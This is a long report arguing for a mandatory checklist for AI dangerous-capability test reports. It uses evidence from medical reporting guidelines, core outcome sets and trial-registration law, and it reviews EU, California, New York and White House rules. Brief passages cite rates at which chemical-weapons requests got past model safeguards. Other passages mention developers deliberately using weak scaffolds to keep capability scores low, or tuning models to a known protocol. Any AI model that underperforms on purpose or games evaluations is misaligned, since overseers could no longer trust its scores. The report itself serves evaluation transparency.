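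*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a compulsory ARRIVE checklist at PLOS ONE, a large online journal. Before peer review, authors in one group had to give the page where they addressed each item. The journal sent a second request to those who didn't comply, but sent their papers to review even if they still didn't, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers.

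In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023), Speich, Mann and colleagues ran two trials in which they emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important and often badly reported items and asked them to check the manuscript for each one. One covered manuscripts reporting trial results at seven journals. The other covered trial protocols at BMJ Open, with items from SPIRIT, the reporting guideline for protocols.

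Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested having a specialist check manuscripts against CONSORT. All 24 manuscripts in their trial had been submitted to BMJ Open with a completed CONSORT checklist. For 12 of them, a doctoral student with expertise in CONSORT used the checklist to find where the manuscript covered eight core items, judged whether the text was adequate, and wrote specific requests for whatever was missing. The other 12 went through ordinary peer review.

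| Intervention | Manuscripts analysed | Items reported with it | Items reported without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored checklist for authors (Hopewell and colleagues) | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
| Compulsory ARRIVE checklist (Hair and colleagues) | 672 | 39.5% (median) | 36.8% (median) | One of 38 subitems clearly improved |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial results (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
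| Reminder to reviewers of protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Check by a specialist (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 88% (7.01 of 8) | 71% (5.68 of 8) | 18 points (4 to 32), adjusted for starting scores |

The tailored checklist and the reminders may still have some effect. The intervals from their trials include a gain of several points, but exclude the 15 points that Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for.

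The PLOS ONE result needs careful interpretation because its main measure was very demanding. Hair and colleagues counted the papers that reported all 38 ARRIVE subitems, and found none in either group. Even if authors reported each subitem 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 14% of papers would have reported them all (0.95³⁸). The results for individual subitems are more useful. Details of how the animals were kept appeared in 74% of papers with the checklist and 52% without. An analysis that the team had not planned also suggested better reporting of whether researchers had assigned animals at random, which 41.5% of papers stated with the checklist and 29.1% without. But most subitems changed little, and the policy increased the typical time for a paper to reach an academic editor from 9 days to 13.

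The specialist's check had the largest effect, but the trial included only 24 manuscripts. Editors rejected six of them after peer review, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate the scores those papers would have reached. Without the six, the gain was larger, at 1.75 items out of eight. The gain disappeared in the most pessimistic scenario, where the rejected papers in the specialist's group would not have improved and those in the other group would have reached the maximum score, but that scenario is far-fetched. Of the nine revised papers that the specialist had checked, six reached the maximum score and two more improved. Of the other nine, three improved slightly and none rose to the maximum.

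### Why a specialist succeeds where a reminder fails

Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers are unpaid, already busy and not necessarily better than authors at applying reporting guidelines. It's also possible that the reviewers asked for the missing details and the authors ignored them. The specialist at BMJ Open had the time and the expertise, and his requests were hard to misread. In one, he asked authors to say exactly who did not know which treatment patients were getting, since the paper only called the trial "double-blind".

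Two earlier trials at Medicina Clínica, a Spanish medical journal, had similar results. In one, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues randomly varied whether the usual reviewers of 115 papers were sent a suggested reporting guideline and whether a statistician also reviewed the paper. Suggesting a guideline raised quality by 0.9 points on a scale from 36 to 180, which could easily be chance. Adding a statistician raised it by 5.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7).

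In the later trial, a senior statistician reviewed papers against the relevant guideline and asked for missing items. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, found that 43% of papers with this extra review improved, compared with 20% of those without. On the trial's main measure, a five-point scale of overall quality, the gain was only 0.25 points, and the confidence interval just included zero (−0.05 to 0.54). Speich and colleagues describe expert checking as having a strong effect in both this trial and the BMJ Open one, which seems to overstate the result of this trial.

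*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools the two Spanish trials, with 152 manuscripts in all, and finds no effect of a checklist on the final manuscript. But one trial only suggested a checklist to reviewers, while the other had a statistician do a full review. These methods seem to differ in effect, so the pooled result is a poor guide to either.

Non-randomised evidence also favours active checking. Blanco and colleagues cite a dental journal where reporting improved greatly after editors themselves checked papers against CONSORT. Shamseer and colleagues describe a study that found trial abstracts were more complete in journals that actively applied the guideline, for instance by emailing authors to ask for a revision.

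When authors use a checklist may also matter. Authors in the 2011 Spanish trial followed ordinary reviewers' suggestions more closely than suggestions based on reporting guidelines. Cobo and colleagues take this as a sign that high standards are hard to meet so late in a study, and advise authors to learn the requirements at the start. If nobody recorded how many attempts a model made at each task, testers can't add the number after the report is drafted.

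Helping authors while they write could avoid some of this. *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) tested a program with a text box for each of a set of CONSORT items, which assembled the answers into a document. According to Hopewell and colleagues, the program made reports more complete but still needed testing under real working conditions. The template that comes with STREAM is similar. Developers are more likely to give full answers if they fill it in during testing rather than just before release.

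The specialist at BMJ Open needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, which Blanco and colleagues call a clear barrier to wider use. That may well be true for a medical journal with thousands of submissions, but there are far fewer dangerous-capability reports. At the same pace of about 11 minutes per item, checking ten items for each of 20 tests would take around 36 hours, or about one person's working week. The real figure could be lower because many answers, such as the model version, would apply to several tests, or higher because a hacking scaffold is harder to describe than how researchers assigned patients to groups. Either way, checking would take very little effort compared with running the tests, provided somebody with the right expertise has the standing to demand answers.

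### Checklists that don't match the paper

A common objection to compulsory checklists is that people will tick the boxes without improving the report. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, tested this on 12 trials picked at random from three journals that require a CONSORT checklist and publish it beside the paper. Six trials needed a CONSORT extension, and none of them had used it. For the other six, they compared the checklist with the published paper on six core items. Only one paper matched its checklist on all six items.

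In one of the mismatches, the authors claimed to have explained how they hid upcoming assignments. The paper said that for each participant they had made a card for every possible order of the test conditions and picked one blindly. That doesn't tell a reader whether the people running the study could have known or changed the order. The authors may have believed they had answered the question. Blanco and colleagues think that some authors misunderstand the items or the level of detail required, and that editors may take a completed checklist as reassurance without reading it closely.

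The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, since one match in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test was also strict, because a paper could fail by giving the information somewhere other than the place listed in the checklist. Still, the BMJ Open trial gives similar evidence from 24 other manuscripts. All were submitted with a completed checklist, but before peer review they adequately reported an average of only about 4.6 of the eight core items. A completed checklist is therefore weak evidence that the paper contains the details.

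Choosing the right checklist can be difficult. In the WebCONSORT trial, authors picked the wrong extension or missed one they needed for nearly a quarter of the manuscripts. Hopewell and colleagues also had to exclude 127 of 324 manuscripts, mostly because editors had wrongly identified them as reports of randomised trials. These errors count against modular checklists such as TRIPOD-LLM and favour a list of ten questions that apply to every test, which leaves fewer choices to get wrong.

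*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found further mismatches in animal research, where authors had marked information about the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant". Only three papers in that study included a checklist, so this is weak evidence. Still, an AI checklist should require a reason for any "not relevant" answer.

### A compulsory checklist that did better

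In May 2013 the Nature journals began to require authors to complete a checklist when revising life-science papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics in other journals. For animal studies, the main question was whether a paper covered random assignment, blinding, the choice of sample size, and any animals left out of the analysis.

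| Item | Nature journals before | Nature journals after | Other journals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 10% | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 5% |
| Choice of sample size | 4% | 64% | 3% |
| Animals left out | 14% | 31% | 12% |

The share of papers that covered all four rose from none of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%) in the Nature journals, while it stayed at about 1% in the other journals. A general improvement across science therefore can't explain the change, but something else at the Nature journals could, because this wasn't a randomised trial. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared Nature with Cell, which had no such checklist, and found a similar result. Reporting of random assignment, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much in Nature as in Cell. The two studies overlap, since both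 include Nature itself.

Much of the gain came from authors admitting that they had not taken a precaution. After the change, 23% of the papers reported blinding, and another 40% stated that the researchers had not used it. Readers of those papers no longer have to guess, so the reporting checklist succeeded, though the result may disappoint someone who wants better experiments. Similarly, when an AI developer writes "we did not check the grader", readers can discount the score accordingly.

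It isn't clear why this checklist worked so much better than the one at PLOS ONE. Asking during revision can't be the whole explanation, because WebCONSORT did that too. The Nature journals put considerable effort into working with authors on the checklist, while PLOS ONE never looked at the answers. That difference may explain the gap, and it fits the results from BMJ Open, but nobody has tested it directly.

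### Prediction models before and after TRIPOD

TRIPOD, the guideline for studies of medical prediction models, is the closer precedent for AI tests, and its early record is weak. *TRIPOD statement: a preliminary pre-post analysis* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi et al., 2020) compared 32 papers published before the guideline appeared in 2015 with 38 published afterwards, all in leading general medical journals. The earlier papers reported 74% of the checklist items and the later ones 76%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4 to 7 percentage points. Papers that cited TRIPOD reported no more of the items than the earlier papers did.

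Reporting was much worse outside those journals. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus et al., 2018) examined 146 papers from 2014 in the leading journals of 37 medical fields. The typical paper reported 44% of the items. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro et al., 2022) found a typical figure of 39% across 152 papers from 2018 and 2019. The two samples differ too much to show that reporting got worse, but they give no sign that publishing TRIPOD had solved the problem. Only about 5% of the machine-learning papers fully specified the model, the item closest to naming the exact model variant in an AI report. All of these papers predate the 2024 version, TRIPOD+AI.

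The REMARK guideline for studies of tumour markers, which help predict the course of a cancer, had a similarly small effect. *Did the reporting of prognostic studies of tumour markers improve* compared papers from before the guideline with later papers that did not cite it. The average reporting score rose from 53.4% to 57.7%, but in the four journals with papers in both groups it stayed at about 56%.

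### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. The conference had also adopted a policy encouraging authors to submit code, so the increase can't be attributed to the checklist alone. This evidence is also dated, and it concerns academic papers rather than companies' reports on today's models.

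EMNLP, a conference on language processing, followed with its own checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from several language-processing conferences. Papers reported more about training settings and summary statistics after the checklist was introduced. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful authors write better papers, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to tick "yes" even when it is untrue.

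A better test for dangerous-capability reports would be to repeat the 2025 STREAM audit on model reports published since then. Reports already seemed to be getting more detailed, so higher audit scores alone would not show that the checklist helped. The auditors could also track a few details that STREAM doesn't list separately, such as how refusals count toward a model's test score. If those details improved as much as the listed items, the checklist probably did not cause the improvement.

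## Whether more complete reports are easier to compare

The third premise in the case for a mandatory checklist is that readers can compare results once developers report the details. Medicine provides a partial test, because researchers there know a good deal about what stops them from combining studies. Better reporting would not remove many of these obstacles, because nobody collected the data that the comparison needs.

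### What comparison means in medicine

To find out whether a drug works, doctors look for a meta-analysis, which combines several trials into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. A trial's weight is usually 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points, with a standard error of 1, and another finds a drop of 8 points, with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so the combined estimate is (4 × 1 + 8 × 0.25)/1.25, or 4.8 points.

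If a third trial reports a fall of 6 points without a standard error, the reviewers can't give it a weight. Better reporting would solve this, and the 2025 version of CONSORT, by Hopewell and colleagues, includes the precision of every estimated effect. But a fourth trial may have counted strokes without measuring blood pressure. CONSORT covers how authors describe their outcomes, not which ones they choose, so this trial's report could satisfy every item and still add nothing to the meta-analysis.

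Reviewers can sometimes combine results from different scales by dividing each result by the standard deviation of the scores. A gain of 5 points on a pain scale with a standard deviation of 20 becomes 0.25, and a gain of 1 point on a scale with a standard deviation of 2.5 becomes 0.4. This works only if both scales measure the same thing in patients whose scores vary to a similar degree.

Prediction models are often judged by the chance that they give a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who doesn't. In a study of people aged 30 to 80, a heart-attack model can do well on this measure mostly by giving older people higher risks. The same model will usually do worse among people aged 60 to 65. Someone choosing between two models with figures of 0.80 and 0.72 therefore can't tell from those figures which is better if the studies had different kinds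 of patients, even if both studies are fully reported.

Here, though, disclosure can lead to a fair comparison. TRIPOD asks authors to publish the full model, and anyone with both models can run them on the same patients. The report makes a new test possible, and the new test provides the comparison. (Few authors comply, as the audit of machine-learning papers found.)

There seems to be little direct evidence that CONSORT has made trials easier to pool. The evaluations of CONSORT and TRIPOD described earlier counted the items that reports stated, but did not measure whether readers could compare the results more easily. The best available indirect evidence is research on why meta-analyses leave out trials.

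### Results that nobody measured

Yordanov, Dechartres and colleagues (2018), in *Avoidable waste of research related to outcome planning and reporting*, examined 290 Cochrane reviews. For each review, they listed the outcomes that the reviewers considered most important, then checked which of the 2,711 trials contributed to each meta-analysis. Of these trials, 78% were missing from at least one meta-analysis. For trials published since 2010, they looked for a registry entry or protocol to see whether the trial's researchers had planned to measure the missing outcome.

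*Reasons for missing evidence in rehabilitation meta-analyses* (Lazzarini, Yousif and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method on 131 rehabilitation reviews. Reviewers had left 717 of 1,761 eligible trials out of their main meta-analyses. The table covers only registered trials because, without a registry entry or protocol, readers usually can't tell whether an outcome was never measured or was measured but not reported.

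| Why the result was missing | Yordanov and colleagues (461 missing outcomes) | Lazzarini and colleagues (210 omitted trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers had not planned to measure it | 61% | 58% |
| They reported it in a form that reviewers couldn't use | 21% | 10% |
| They planned it but did not report it | 7% | 8% |
| Other reasons | 10% | 24% |

Better reports could have recovered at most the results in the middle two rows, which make up 29% of the missing outcomes in the first study and 18% of the omitted trials in the second. Yordanov and colleagues also estimated how many of the recent trials could have been included in every meta-analysis that omitted them. The figure was 12% with complete reporting alone, and 30% if the trial researchers had also measured the important outcomes that were easy and cheap to add.

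Both teams label the largest group "inadequate planning", which is a little harsh. Reviewers often chose the important outcomes years after the trial began, and the trial's researchers couldn't have known what reviewers would want. The five experts who judged which outcomes were easy to add were also co-authors of the study. But other evidence suggests the same pattern. Saldanha and colleagues found that 51 of 125 systematic reviews could not combine any results for their main outcome. In 21 of the 51, fewer than two studies had measured it, and in another 16, the studies had measured it inconsistently.

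Two companies' hacking scores can be hard to compare even when both companies describe their tests clearly. If one ran its model with a code interpreter and the other ran its model without one, the reports don't include scores for both models under the same conditions, so someone has to run one of the tests again.

### Outcomes that change without notice

Readers also need disclosure to be honest and complete, and even leading journals have struggled to ensure that. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five prominent medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT's website listed all five as endorsing the guideline, which allows researchers to change their outcomes during a trial if they declare and explain the change.

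For each of 67 trials, the team compared the outcomes in the published paper with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial started. They counted a declared change as correct reporting. They found at least one discrepancy in 58 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, or about five per trial.

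These changes matter because a trial with many outcomes will often produce a good result by chance. The trials had about 12 planned secondary outcomes each. If a drug has no effect and its 12 outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Authors who report that one and omit some of the others make the drug look effective, which also biases any meta-analysis that relies on their paper.

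Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 20 | 0 | Rejected all |
| JAMA | 11 | 0 | Rejected all |
| The Lancet | 20 | 16 | Published in print after an average of 150 days |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | Published online, some also in print |
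| BMJ | 2 | 2 | Published online, with one formal correction |

The New England Journal of Medicine, although it is on CONSORT's list, replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It added that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Both this journal and JAMA said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but their papers had included unplanned ones.

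The editors of Annals of Internal Medicine objected that the method was too mechanical and said they had found no discrepancy serious enough to change a trial's interpretation. They may be right about particular trials, since the project did not try to judge whether the changes affected any conclusions. The project also covered only six weeks, more than a decade ago. But its finding that endorsing journals let undeclared changes through is hard to dispute, because the raw data were public and critics had identified only two coding errors among 756 discrepancies.

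AI developers' reports are harder to check this way because there is often no public plan to compare them with. After seeing the results, a developer could decide to count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, instead of reporting the average success rate. Even if the report stated this rule accurately, readers wouldn't know that the developer had chosen it for its effect on the score.

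### Core outcome sets

Medical researchers address the problem of trials measuring different things by agreeing on a core outcome set, the minimum set of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report. *A pilot study assessing the similarity between core outcome sets and outcomes* shows how widely trials differ, citing a review of 8,942 cancer trials in which more than 25,000 outcomes appeared only once or twice, and a survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials that used 2,194 different measurement scales.

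Rheumatology was one of the first fields to agree on which outcomes its trials should measure. In the 1980s, researchers noticed that American trials of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis measured different outcomes from European ones. An initiative called OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) held its first conference in 1992. Two years later, the World Health Organization and the international rheumatology league approved a set of seven outcomes, including pain, swollen joints and physical disability. Trials lasting a year or more were also supposed to X-ray the joints.

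Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, counted how many trials measured the full set. These are the figures for trials shorter than a year:

| Treatment | Up to 1994 | After 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that slow the disease | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Drugs that relieve symptoms | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
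| Biologics (a newer class of drugs) | None tested | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Rehabilitation | 0 of 47 | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The total number of clinical outcomes per trial stayed roughly constant, so researchers weren't just measuring more outcomes. The core set may not explain the whole rise, which began shortly after American and European drug regulators issued their own guidance, based partly on advice from the same rheumatology organisations. Several members of the research team also had leading roles in OMERACT or in COMET, an initiative that promotes core outcome sets across medicine.

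It is less certain that the trials became easier to combine. Kirkham and colleagues think the set "most likely" reduced the differences between trials, but they did not count how many could join a meta-analysis before and after 1994. Researchers also kept using different instruments to measure the same outcome, which a core set allows because it specifies what to measure but not how.

Rheumatoid arthritis also had the highest uptake in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely* (2021). Hughes, Clarke and Williamson looked for studies of the uptake of 337 core outcome sets and found them for only 17. The share of trials measuring the full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Smith, Mansfield and colleagues found that uptake can also decline. The share of hip and knee osteoarthritis trials using the field's core set fell from 61% in 1997–2001 to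 38% in 2012–2016.

Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues (2022), in *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials*, read 95 trials published in late 2019 and early 2020 in the five journals that COMPare had examined, and 93 did not report using a core outcome set. For about two-thirds of those 93, the team found no relevant set available. Where relevant sets did exist, the team paired each trial with them, and the trial covered every core outcome in only 9 of 39 pairings. When the team surveyed the researchers, the barrier they mentioned most often was their own preference about what to measure.

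A short set doesn't guarantee use either. Hughes and colleagues list a set for spinal cord injury with a single outcome, which only 3% of trials measured, but the set dates from 2007 and the study covered trials back to 1946. Some cases are encouraging. For example, 12 trials in six countries have adopted a core set for preterm birth, according to *A core outcome set for perinatal interventions for congenital diaphragmatic hernia*. Still, Williamson, de Ávila Oliveira and colleagues (2020) read 100 Cochrane reviews from early 2019 for *Assessing the relevance and uptake of core outcome sets*, and found that the reviewers in 40 of them complained of inconsistent outcomes.

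### Adjusting afterwards or agreeing beforehand

Testers can make results easier to compare either by disclosing their settings, so that readers can adjust for the differences, or by agreeing on common settings before they start. How much disclosure helps depends on the setting.

| How two tests differed | Can a reader adjust for it? | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks from one benchmark | Yes, if enough tasks overlap | Results for each task, with shared labels |
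| Refusals counted differently | Yes | The number of refusals |
| Five attempts and three attempts | Yes, by reducing five to three | The number of successes on each task |
| Large and small token budgets | Usually, by using the smaller one | Scores at several budgets |
| Different graders | Only if someone regrades the answers | The saved answers |
| Different scaffolds | No | A new run |
| Different safeguards, beyond counting refusals | No | A new run |

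Adjustment works only when it means recounting or discarding existing results. Likewise, medical reviewers who obtain data on individual patients can recalculate an average as a percentage, but they can't recover a blood pressure that nobody measured.

Reporting details therefore makes results comparable for some items on the list but not for others. Reporting the scaffold does not make results comparable, yet in tests where a model works through many steps, the scaffold can matter more than anything else on the list except the model itself.

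### One protocol for every model

The AI counterpart of a core outcome set is a common-protocol run, in which every model takes the test under one fixed set-up. The developer would publish this score beside the one from its own best set-up:

> Under [protocol and version], the model scored [score]. In our own best set-up, it scored [score]. The two set-ups differed in [list].

Experience with core sets suggests that the protocol has to be specific. Just as trials that agree only to measure pain can still measure it differently, developers who agree only to run CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications, could still choose different tools, budgets and rules for counting attempts. The protocol would have to fix all of these, along with the benchmark release and the grader.

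A developer that still has last year's model can retest it under a new protocol straight away. In medicine, a core outcome set helps only trials that start after its publication, and those can take a long time to show up in the evidence. *Effects of Interprofessional Collaborative Practice in Older Adults' Hip Fractures Care* reviews a field whose core outcome set is more than a decade old, yet 46% of the trials it includes predate that set.

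Alternatively, one outside tester can run every model. The UK's AISI did this when it tested three OpenAI models on the same simulated company network. Gray Swan, an AI security company, does something similar on a larger scale with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes the results. In November 2026 it reported that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1.4% of attempts, compared with 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A reader can compare these figures with more confidence than figures from the companies' own reports.

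However, most of the tracker's results concern safeguards and behaviour, not what a model could do with its safeguards off. Testing those capabilities would require each developer to give the outside tester a version that doesn't refuse. Gray Swan's coverage is also uneven, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. An outside tester might also use different set-ups for different models, so it would still have to state its settings for each one.

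### The case against a fixed set-up

A common protocol will understate what some models can do. A company may have trained its model to keep notes in a certain way or to use particular tools, and a set-up without them will miss part of the model's capability. The leading model on ARC-AGI-3 changed between set-ups, which suggests that no set-up is neutral.

This is a serious objection for dangerous capabilities. A model that does badly because the format is unfamiliar, as a student might in an exam, may be released with too few safeguards, and attackers won't limit themselves to the official scaffold.

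The usual reply is to report both numbers. To see how much this helps, suppose a developer has to add safeguards when its model can solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks.

| | Common protocol | Developer's best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 75% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% |

A reader who sees only the common protocol results would think A is the less capable model and well under the threshold. A looks more capable in the developers' own runs, but its lead could be due to a better scaffold. Together, the results show that B does better when both models have the same tools, and that A needs the extra safeguards. Decisions about safeguards should use the higher score, because a score shows only that a model can do at least that well. The common protocol results are more useful for comparing companies and tracking progress over time.

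The two numbers can't show how B would perform in A's scaffold. B might reach 80% there, which would make it the more dangerous model. B's developer or an outside tester could find out if A's developer is willing to share the scaffold. Otherwise, the question will remain unanswered, however complete both reports are.

Publishing both scores also helps readers spot weak testing. A developer that wants a low biology score could use a weak scaffold and call it the best one. If its "best" score were clearly below the common one, readers would know that the developer hadn't tried hard enough. This sets a minimum, though a low one if the common protocol is itself weak.

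Medical researchers have similar complaints about core sets. In interviews for *Exploring the perspectives of selectors and collecters of trial outcome data*, most participants spoke positively about the sets, but some found them too long, partly irrelevant or a possible obstacle to new ideas. Williamson and colleagues stress that a core set is only a minimum and that researchers remain free to measure anything else. This addresses the worry about new ideas better than the worry about length. An AI protocol that covered every test in a model report would double much of the work, so it makes sense to start with the few tests that companies already share, especially those where the scaffold matters most.

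A fixed protocol also gets out of date. In 2007 an OMERACT conference recognised fatigue as an important outcome for people with rheumatoid arthritis. By 2013 neither the American nor the European rheumatology organisation had approved an update to the core set, and only 4 of the 19 trials published since 2007 in Kirkham and colleagues' sample had reported fatigue. A six-year delay would be far too long for AI, but replacing the protocol every few months would make new results impossible to compare with those of older models unless someone ran the older models again. A reasonable compromise is to revise the protocol about once a year and run several older models under both versions.

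Developers could also tune their models to a protocol they know in advance, which would raise the common score without making the models more capable in general. Keeping the tasks private, as Gray Swan does, makes this harder. But the scaffold would probably have to be public so that developers could use it, and a model can become unusually good at working inside one scaffold, just as it can at answering one set of questions.

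## What it would take to make the list mandatory

The last premise in the case for the list is that someone can hold developers to it, by means that could range from a recommendation to a fine.

| Grade of "mandatory" | What it involves | What happens if a developer leaves out the token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | An influential body recommends the list | Nothing |
| Required at submission | A report must come with a completed list | The developer writes "standard budget" and carries on |
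| Checked | Someone compares the answers with the report or the logs | The developer gets a request for the number |
| Backed by a penalty | Non-compliance has a cost, such as a rejected paper, a fine or a blocked release | The developer supplies the number or pays |

A penalty doesn't guarantee a check, because a law can threaten large fines while nobody looks at who has complied.

Most leading medical journals endorse CONSORT, but far fewer require a completed checklist, and only a few have had someone check papers against it. Journals could also reject papers that fall short, but the New England Journal of Medicine, for one, has never required compliance.

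The same journals have enforced a simpler requirement with a real penalty. In 2005 a group of leading medical editors began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not publicly registered. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that registrations on the main US register rose by 73% in those five months. An editor can check a registration number in seconds, and researchers need to publish in journals. AI developers publish their model reports on their own websites, where no editor can reject them, so someone else would have to impose the penalty.

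### Medicine's legal duty to report

The US Congress made reporting a legal requirement for many drug and device trials in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Sponsors must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. They fill in a structured form that covers how many people started and finished, what the outcomes were and which side effects occurred. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them more than $10,000 a day for late results, so a sponsor that is a year late could owe over $3.6 million.

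In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the 4,209 trials with results due, and at any point for 64%. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018. The FDA had not fined anyone by the time of the study, and it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

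Sponsors posted most of the results they were legally required to post, even though the penalty for not posting went unused, but the study can't show how many would have done so without the legal duty. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials complied much more often than those with few. Large AI companies might therefore comply fairly well even with weak enforcement.

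The study was possible only because the law applies to trials already on a register, which let the team count the missing results as well as the posted ones. There is no register of dangerous-capability tests, so nobody could calculate the same percentage for AI.

### What AI laws and agreements require

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing text to the ten-item list. Companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to large-scale risks. They must describe the tasks, the scoring, how they brought out the model's abilities, and how its scores compare across model versions, across test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation,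 which would help a regulator spot a faulty grader.

That covers about half of the ten items in general terms. No separate entry covers the number of attempts or how refusals count, so a company could describe its scoring and still omit both. The public also sees much less than the AI Office, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

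Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires far less detail. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish "summaries" of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved (the law is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). None of the ten items appears in the law. A developer could comply with a sentence such as "our tests found no significant increase in biological risk". An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

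New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires summaries. A stricter earlier version would have required large developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Those records would have covered most of the ten items, but would not necessarily have been public. The law firm Wiley's account of the final law, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not mention this requirement. It describes transparency reports modelled on California's.

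Both legislatures wanted more than summaries. The findings in SB 53 and in New York's amending bill, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, both describe the disclosures the public needs as "mandatory, standardized, and objective", but neither law provides a standard format for test results.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. In December the signatories set deadlines of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says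 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which gives no date by which the auditors must finish. The standards concern the companies' own controls, such as keeping models out of systems they shouldn't enter, and neither article mentions a duty to publish test results.

| Text | What developers must report about their tests | Who receives it | Items on the list that it names | Maximum penalty |
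|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | All relevant results, with a description of the methods | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | About half, in general terms | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The public | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Summaries of risk assessments | The public | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
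| White House accord | Nothing specified | Not applicable | None | None |

Congress could go further. The newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, but none is law.

### Routes that need no new law

New York could make the list binding by regulation. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office may add "reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". A rule requiring developers to answer ten questions about every test result they publish would seem to fall within that power, although a developer might challenge it in court.

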